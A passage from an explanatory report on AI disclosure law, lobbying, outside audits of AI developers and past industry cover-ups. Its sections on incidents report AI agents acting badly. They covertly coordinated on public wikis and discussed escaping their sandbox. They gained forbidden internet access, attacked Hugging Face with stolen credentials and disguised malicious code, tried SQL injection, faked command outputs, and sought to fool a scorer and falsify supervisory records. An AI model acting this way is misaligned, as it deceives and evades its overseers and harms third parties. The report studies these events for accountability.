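Other Californian employees can rely on an older state law, but only for reports of suspected illegal conduct. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, says Californian law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes from this that the three OpenAI researchers probably don't qualify as whistleblowers in law. That holds for anything they told Greenblatt, but SB 53 could cover their internal complaints about unreadable models if their jobs fall within its definition and they reasonably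 saw a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A court may, however, find a worry about future designs too general.

The federal bill would help more when a risk is lawful, because it covers a company's failure to respond to a specific danger even if the company is breaking no law. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add a ban on using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage protected reports. It also wants Congress to protect people who go public when other routes have failed or serious danger is imminent.

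The EU whistleblower directive already protects some public disclosures, and the Commission's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But the directive applies only to suspected breaches of EU law, and it gives little help to an employee dismissed in San Francisco. Under the European code of practice, signatories should not retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks, even if no one has broken a law. Meta has refused to sign the code.

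Many reports about real incidents would still be unprotected in California. If an OpenAI engineer had found the agents' messages on DseWiki in August 2026 and emailed the site's owner, SB 53 would not have prevented OpenAI from dismissing the engineer for breaching confidentiality. The messages had injured nobody and probably broke none of the AI laws, and the owner is not an authority.

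## How companies shape disclosure rules

California and New York considered stricter reporting rules than the ones they adopted. AI developers, their investors and their trade associations argued against the stricter versions. Developers know what a reporting duty would cost and whether their engineers could meet a deadline, so lawmakers would write worse rules without hearing from them.

Lobbying becomes misleading when the public can't tell who is paying for an argument, or when someone misstates what a bill requires. In 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator told California lawmakers that an AI safety bill, SB 1047, could send developers to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. This was wrong, because the bill's criminal penalty was for perjury and applied to people who knowingly lied to the state.

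### Stricter bills and the laws that replaced them

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53 followed in 2025. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after its sponsors agreed to amend it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | First RAISE text | Final RAISE Act |
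|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a theft of model weights that injures nobody | Yes, if it raised the risk of a catastrophe | No | Yes, if it raised the risk of a catastrophe | No |
| Report a model acting without a user's request | Yes, on the same condition | Only if it causes death or injury, or involves deceiving the developer | Yes, on the same condition | As SB 53 |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
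| Public risk report with each new model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Under the earlier wording, OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face break-in to a state within 72 hours, though it could still have argued that the break-in didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe. SB 1047 would also have required a yearly third-party audit and a published summary of it, which SB 53 doesn't require. But SB 53 is stronger in some respects, since it added the public risk reports, the summaries on internal models and the ban on misleading statements.

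OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's Jason Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He didn't object to incident reporting, so the companies' opposition doesn't fully explain why that requirement failed.

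The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following a European or federal arrangement. The law now allows for a federal one, though OpenAI's request may not have caused that change.

In New York, the AI Alliance, a group whose members include Meta and IBM, called the first version of the RAISE Act unworkable and advertised against it. Governor Hochul then proposed replacing most of the bill with wording from California's law. In the final deal, the bill's sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lost the broader definition of an incident, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the deal.

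### Attempts to override state law

Federal *pre-emption* means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration then moved against state AI laws without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

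In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's senate, calling HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia, "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill, which died in the state senate, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue them for retaliation.

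None of these federal actions offered a reporting duty to replace the ones they threatened, but two proposals in the House of Representatives did offer something. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of the leading developers (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). No state requires audits that often, so developers might have had to disclose more under the draft than without it. But 203 state lawmakers objected to the freeze, and Fiefia later told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

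Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, in which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would stay in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan, whose party will control the House from January, might go ahead without him.

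Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, says the aim is one national standard. He argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. The CCIA also estimates that pre-empting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

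The argument about small businesses is weak for incident reporting by frontier developers, because the three states' definitions of an incident barely differ and any company large enough to be fined can afford to send similar reports to three offices. The argument is reasonable for AI law in general, where states define products differently and legislate on everything from hiring to chatbots.

### Refusing to sign the European code

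Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said other parts of the code would harm innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach.

Meta and xAI both refused openly and gave reasons. xAI's refusal matters much less for disclosure than Meta's, because xAI signed the chapter that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. It did not sign the chapter on documenting models for regulators and business customers.

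The AI Act itself still requires Meta to report serious incidents, but it sets no deadline more specific than "without undue delay". A signatory that reports a serious cybersecurity breach on the tenth day has missed the code's five-day deadline. If Meta reported one on the tenth day, the Commission would first have to argue that ten days was too long.

### The executive order of June 2026

A government can also leave disclosure voluntary. In January 2024 the Biden administration began using a 1950 law on defence production to require some developers to give the Commerce Department safety test results before release. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*. President Trump revoked the order behind the requirement on his first day back in office in 2025.

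By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration wanted to see models before their release, because systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become good at finding software flaws. A draft executive order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before release. Some industry officials pushed for as little as 14, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. Trump was due to announce the order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony after pressure from industry insiders. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

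The order Trump signed on 2 June asks developers for access to their models up to 30 days before release. Straight Arrow News' *New executive order asks AI companies to share models with Trump admin* reports that the order makes participation voluntary and bars mandatory requirements. The pressure and the shorter period are both documented, but Trump's worry about China could have led him to the same result.

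Like the companies, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology had doubts, though he had not seen the final text. He thought early testing made sense but warned that an opaque review could let an administration block a model for political reasons. Publishing the tests and the reasons for each decision would address much of his concern. The order gives the government 30 days to get information but does not guarantee that the public will get any.

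### What companies and their opponents spend

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports combined spending of about $7.5 million by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia in the same quarter, and about $37 million since the start of 2024. The quarterly figure is uncertain because Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the companies' own filings and gets $5.79 million, a gap it attributes to different accounting methods.

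These totals don't show how much the companies spent on disclosure rules. Anthropic's filing also lists export controls, children's safety and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's list includes protection from antitrust law for competitors that share information, which could make it easier for developers to warn one another about incidents.

Election spending was much larger. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest AI network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and one set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and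 his wife are also among its largest donors. Its main opponent, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's spending showed that writing a disclosure law could make a politician a target, but it did not put an opponent of such laws in the seat. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

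Some of the money is hard to trace. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to the journalists who reported the payments.

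Public First also has an affiliated non-profit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit millions of dollars on condition that none of the money went to elections. Anthropic announced the gift, so readers of the non-profit's arguments can at least take the donor's interests into account.

### What policy experts see

Spending records don't show private meetings, friendships or the power to define a problem. Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied these forms of influence in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, using 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American, and did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

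They asked about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's influence produces policy that puts private interests above the public's. They listed ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Way of influencing policy | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
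| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Managing information means withholding facts that policymakers need or publicising only favourable ones. One expert cited how little OpenAI had published about GPT-4 as an example. A company that discloses little about its models weakens the case for making it disclose more, because lawmakers don't know what it has withheld.

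Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. A majority feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The sample is small, and the counts measure how often experts raised a subject, not how well a method works. The low figure for donations is out of date because the interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future existed.

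### When companies ask for binding rules

OpenAI published a policy paper on the day Trump signed his order, asking for much more than the order contained. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted a binding national framework, compulsory government testing of the most powerful models before release, and independent audits. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that Altman was urging lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals. The two positions are compatible because OpenAI would have to hand over a model for testing but would still decide whether to launch it. In September the company again called for mandatory national rules.

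On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for compulsory testing, outside evaluators with "employee-like access" and a power to block models whose safeguards had not kept up, according to KTVU. Hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they proposed shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and promised to publish OpenAI's progress on one technical measure of model capability.

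The bills that large developers supported don't fit well with sceptics' suspicion that these companies want rules their competitors can't afford. SB 53 covers only models trained with enormous computing power, and smaller companies face no fines. Only three of the 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study touched on using AI policy to affect competition, and one expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

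A more modest commercial motive fits better. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors bear the same cost. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework and system cards when it endorsed SB 53, so complying cost it less than it cost a rival that published little. The Decoder points out that compulsory testing could also restrict cheap Chinese models or shut them out of the American market. The three bills Amodei backed in his November essay would tighten controls on exports of AI chips and related technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They would hold back Chinese developers without requiring Anthropic to disclose anything.

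Anthropic's record still offers some evidence that its concern is sincere. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year freeze in 2025, when staying silent would not have hurt him, and the company backed a state law that exposes it to fines. Its support for SB 1047 was more guarded and came after it had helped narrow the bill.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2023 *Time* published a document in which the company had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should act, and in March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. It supported the final version of the RAISE Act. Brockman's donations helped fund the campaign against one of the act's authors, but they were personal. *The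 New York Times* reported that he withdrew a further gift of $25 million in September 2026.

OpenAI may sincerely prefer one strong federal law to several state ones. But while Congress has yet to pass one, OpenAI has asked for relief from rules that states were ready to enforce. Trahan's revised bill would be a better test of that preference than another essay, because it would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, while leaving stricter state laws in force.

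## How outsiders check what companies say

Trahan's bill would require some audits, but outsiders already check what developers say about their models. Some search the public web for traces of stray agents, and a few have read a developer's raw logs on its premises. Outsiders can confirm more with deeper access, but the developer decides whether to grant it and usually has a say in what they publish.

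### Traces on the public web

The Nightingale researchers were able to study the agents on DseWiki without OpenAI's help. According to SiliconANGLE, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and counted more than 3,700 names, including "OAIResearchMar26". About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service.

Usernames containing "OpenAI" and traffic from Azure servers are weak evidence on their own that the agents were OpenAI's, because anyone can choose such a name or rent such a server. Visits to the wiki from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco were better evidence. These visitors browsed the way a person would, and they first appeared on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped editing. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents used wiki sites as message boards, so the attribution no longer depends on this evidence.

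The visits may also indicate when OpenAI learned about the wiki. If an employee read the agents' messages on 21 June, somebody at the company knew about it 75 days before Reuters reported it. But an address doesn't identify the visitor or show whether they understood the messages or told a manager, though OpenAI's internal records might.

Public traces also left it unclear what the agents were supposed to be doing. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the setting as "likely" an internal test of hacking abilities, while SiliconANGLE describes timed exercises in looking things up on the web. The reported duration also varies, from about a month to two months (Fortune, 2026).

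Researchers at Transluce and their collaborators searched the records of a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to fetch pages (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*). They found more than 200,000 requests made on 17 June to a US Department of Education website. The requests combined a school year, four states and a measure of race-based bullying, which matched a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai".

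The match suggests that someone had asked the agents to find a statistic, not to hack anything. But one request contained a crude, unsuccessful *SQL injection*, which adds an always-true condition to try to make the database ignore its normal filters. In the 40 seconds before it, the agents had tried odd values for the state, such as −1 and 999. Cable and colleagues write that the purpose of those queries is unclear without the agents' reasoning, which only the developer would have.

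Thirteen of 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada carried an attack. The researchers seem right to be cautious about blaming OpenAI for them, since agents from two developers could easily find the same public archive as a way around restrictions.

Volunteers keep finding more sites where agents have gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). But they can find only what agents leave in places that keep public records, so a search of the open web would probably not have turned up the Medicare breach.

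### Tests of the models themselves

Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. A tester with an ordinary account can measure how often a released model makes things up or obeys a malicious instruction, and other people can repeat the test. But the tester can't see what results the developer got from the same test, or whether the developer softened or withheld the bad ones.

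An outside tester also sees only the released product. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, but OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the evaluation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers get. Even a thorough test of the public version would have revealed little about what hundreds of unfiltered agents would do together.

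Testing before release gives outsiders a chance to find problems before customers do. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra this way. Such results describe the version the developer handed over, and the developer may change the model before launch. Developers may never give pre-release testers a model they don't plan to release, such as the one that led the Hugging Face attack.

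A tester that runs the agents itself has a big advantage because it holds the logs. The institute recorded unauthorised actions by its test agents in July and took only about a week to report them, presumably because it did not have to ask a developer what the agents had done. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covers these actions.

### Inside OpenAI's records

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically. According to The Decoder, it also wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

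OpenAI gave the outside reviewers about 1.2 million entries from the agents' improvised message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The reviewers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted this limitation in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board.

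To check that the larger set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check required access to the records, since nobody could have run it on a selection of quotations in a company's blog post.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main research model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. The transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had faked the output of a command in at least 96 of them, though every fake the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

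Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. They found no case of Sol lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

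### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The two reports differ most in what they cover. OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents did and why. Under the agreement, the investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

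Those exclusions matter because they cover the most damaging facts about the company. OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using such a board, and the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later, heavy activity by the agents crashed the software repository that hosted the board. After finding that agents had taken over the repository, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack began.

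OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. A company has little reason to invent an account like that, but it may have left out something worse. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication, and checking it was not part of their work.

The reports also give different impressions of the agents' motive. According to OpenAI, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out, within hours, how to generate the answer to any task. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any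 such check.

The accounts are compatible, since some agents may have wanted solutions as well. But stealing answers is ordinary cheating, and these agents were also working on ways to falsify the records people use to supervise them. Someone who read only OpenAI's version could easily miss how much of the agents' effort went into that.

Forlini notes that OpenAI's account leaves out the exact prompt it gave the agents and includes no code. Hugging Face's account, published on 29 July, contains code and evidence from its systems. A victim's records are useful for checking a developer's account because the developer doesn't control them.

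### How independent the investigation was

An outside investigation is more independent if the developer doesn't choose the investigator, pay for the work, limit the evidence or control the report. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood met some of these conditions more fully than others.

| Test | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Choice of investigator | OpenAI asked them |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
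| Access | Raw transcripts and interviews, but not the main model or OpenAI's systems; OpenAI set the dates |
| Right to publish | They could describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

The payment is the least worrying part of the arrangement, because the investigators used the free credits to analyse OpenAI's data and METR's standard policy is to take no fee for this kind of assessment.

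OpenAI's power to redact is more serious, though the investigators reduced the problem by publishing a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals disclosed in the report. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than 100, and they edited the structure and tone in response to its comments. OpenAI could therefore shape the text. Negotiating over redactions can also delay publication, even if a company has no formal right to delay it.

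METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Contract terms would not remove this pressure as long as developers can refuse the next investigation.

Outside investigators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, its main technical contact for METR, five weeks after the report came out, which may make people less forthcoming with the next team.

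### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues described this level in January 2026 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, but they want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.

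They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The Hugging Face investigation shows how far off AAL-4 is, because the investigators couldn't rule out deception by their own analysis software.

That investigation was probably closer to an unusually deep AAL-1 assessment than to AAL-2. The team used raw transcripts and staff interviews, which resemble what AAL-2 requires, but it studied only one incident, and its scope excluded the company's safety decisions.

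Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days, for instance after an update. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accounting firms that audit listed American companies. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. That interest is a good reason to want the supervisory body, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

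### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company could see problems while staff are still deciding how to respond. One at OpenAI on 27 June might have asked why the evaluation was still running. The METR and Redwood team arrived more than a month later and had to reconstruct events from the evidence that survived.

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic already does at least a version of this, giving METR's staff nearly the same access as its employees, except to model architectures. Altman's pledge doesn't show how much access OpenAI's evaluators have now.

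Embedded evaluators help the public only if they can report what they see. An evaluator with full access and a strict confidentiality agreement may improve a company's decisions, but outsiders would still have to rely on the company's own account.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that skipped its audit would break its public promise, but that would not by itself be illegal.

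From 2028, Illinois will require developers covered by its law to undergo yearly independent audits, so they will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by not inviting anyone. How much the public learns will still depend on who picks the auditor, what records the auditor can demand and how much of the report the company can remove.

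## How earlier industries concealed hazards, and how AI compares

Critics often compare AI developers with the American cigarette companies. In the 1950s nobody outside those companies could demand to see their research on smoking, and about forty years passed before the public read any of it. Leaks, lawsuits and journalists have since made public internal files from several industries that knew about a hazard before the public did, so the ways they concealed it can now be compared with AI developers' conduct.

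### Tobacco

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and told his employer that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. By the end of the year the popular press was reporting the evidence. On 14 December the heads of almost every major American cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to fight the evidence through public relations, according to Trinity College's *Fake News*.

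Three weeks later the companies ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954) as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also promised to cooperate closely with public health authorities and to pay for research through the new committee.

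The tobacco industry paid for research into other possible causes of cancer, such as hormones and "nervous tension", as Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) recount in *The Science for Profit Model*, a review of how eight industries influenced science. Such studies could be sound and still draw attention away from cigarettes. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how the industry's lawyers helped choose which projects to fund.

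Some people in the industry were franker in private. Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a July 1963 memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1969 somebody at the same company wrote "Doubt is our product" in a proposal to put defensive text into cigarette advertisements. The author, whose identity is uncertain according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, also wrote that a controversy would let the industry put across "the real facts about smoking and health", and so may have sincerely believed the industry's case. That excuse doesn't work for the company's position on addiction. In 1994, three decades after Yeaman's memo, its chief executive and six others told Congress they believed nicotine was not addictive.

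The truth became public because Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm used by Brown & Williamson, had taken copies of the tobacco company's documents. According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, copies reached Congress and Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, whose copies came from a sender called "Mr. Butts". *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the first series of scholarly papers on the documents. Lawsuits then forced the release of many more, and the Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco now holds 14 million tobacco company documents.

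The US government sued the cigarette manufacturers for fraud. The companies argued that their 1954 pledges had been true when made and that they had kept them. A trial judge rejected this argument in 2006 and found that the manufacturers had conspired for 50 years to deceive the public about the health effects and addictiveness of cigarettes. The D.C. Circuit upheld that finding in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009).

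### Asbestos

Breathing asbestos dust can cause cancer and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. By 1930, doctors knew about asbestosis, and a British government study had found it in many textile workers. In 1935, the editor of the American trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to print something about the disease. Until then, the magazine had published nothing about it, at the manufacturers' request.

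Simpson consulted Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company. "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are," Simpson wrote. Brown agreed that it was best for the companies if asbestosis got as little publicity as possible.

The following year several manufacturers began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on terms that let them decide whether to publish the results. The laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, reported in 1943 that many of his mice had developed tumours. He thought the experiment needed repeating, but he died in 1946. The laboratory published its asbestos work in 1951, after the sponsors had the references to tumours removed.

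Lawyers for injured workers obtained Simpson's correspondence in 1977, 42 years after he wrote it. Medical journals had covered asbestosis all along, but that would have been little help to a factory worker who relied on his employer for warnings. The industry later hired consultants to cast doubt on the health effects and on compensation claims. It still promotes the "safe use" of chrysotile, the most common type of asbestos, according to *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*.

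### PFAS

PFAS are long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans, fabric treatments and firefighting foam. DuPont bought one of them, known as PFOA or C8, from 3M to make Teflon. For *The Devil they Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff read all 39 documents in a collection that the lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained by suing DuPont. They compared what the two companies knew with what scientists had published.

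In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses, and recommended handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 the company's own laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1978 a company doctor noticed an unusually high number of raised liver enzyme readings among exposed workers. DuPont had two laboratories retest the samples, and the laboratories defined "normal" differently. DuPont adopted the more permissive range and judged there was no conclusive evidence of a problem.

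Around 1980 DuPont asked about the pregnancies of workers exposed to C-8. Two of eight babies had been born with defects of the eyes or face. Eight births are too few to establish a cause, but 3M had seen eye defects in animals, and DuPont moved women away from the chemical. It then told employees in 1981 that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont". That may have been literally true, since nobody had proved the cause, but any woman working there would have wanted to know about the two babies.

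Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer, sued DuPont in 1998, and his lawyer had the internal studies by the time the case was settled in 2001. In 2004 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused DuPont of breaking a law that requires companies to report substantial risks from their chemicals. DuPont settled without admitting liability, agreeing to pay $10.25 million and fund $6.2 million of environmental projects, together less than 2% of a year's revenue from PFOA. A panel of scientists funded by another settlement began publishing its findings on human disease in 2011. According to Gaber and colleagues, the companies knew the chemical was toxic forty years before the public health community did.

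Gaber and colleagues conclude that the two companies relied more on silence than on manufactured doubt. Their 39 documents came from one lawyer's cases, however, and may not be typical of the companies' files. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other internal documents that describe a plan to "command the science". There is also some evidence of strategic ignorance. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* calls it remarkable that the early results did so little to prompt the companies to study the risks in depth.

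### Exxon's climate projections

Historians usually have to judge what a company knew from memos and letters, but Exxon's scientists left numerical projections that outsiders could check. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every global temperature projection they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Of the 16 they found, 12 came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run themselves, mostly with academic colleagues.

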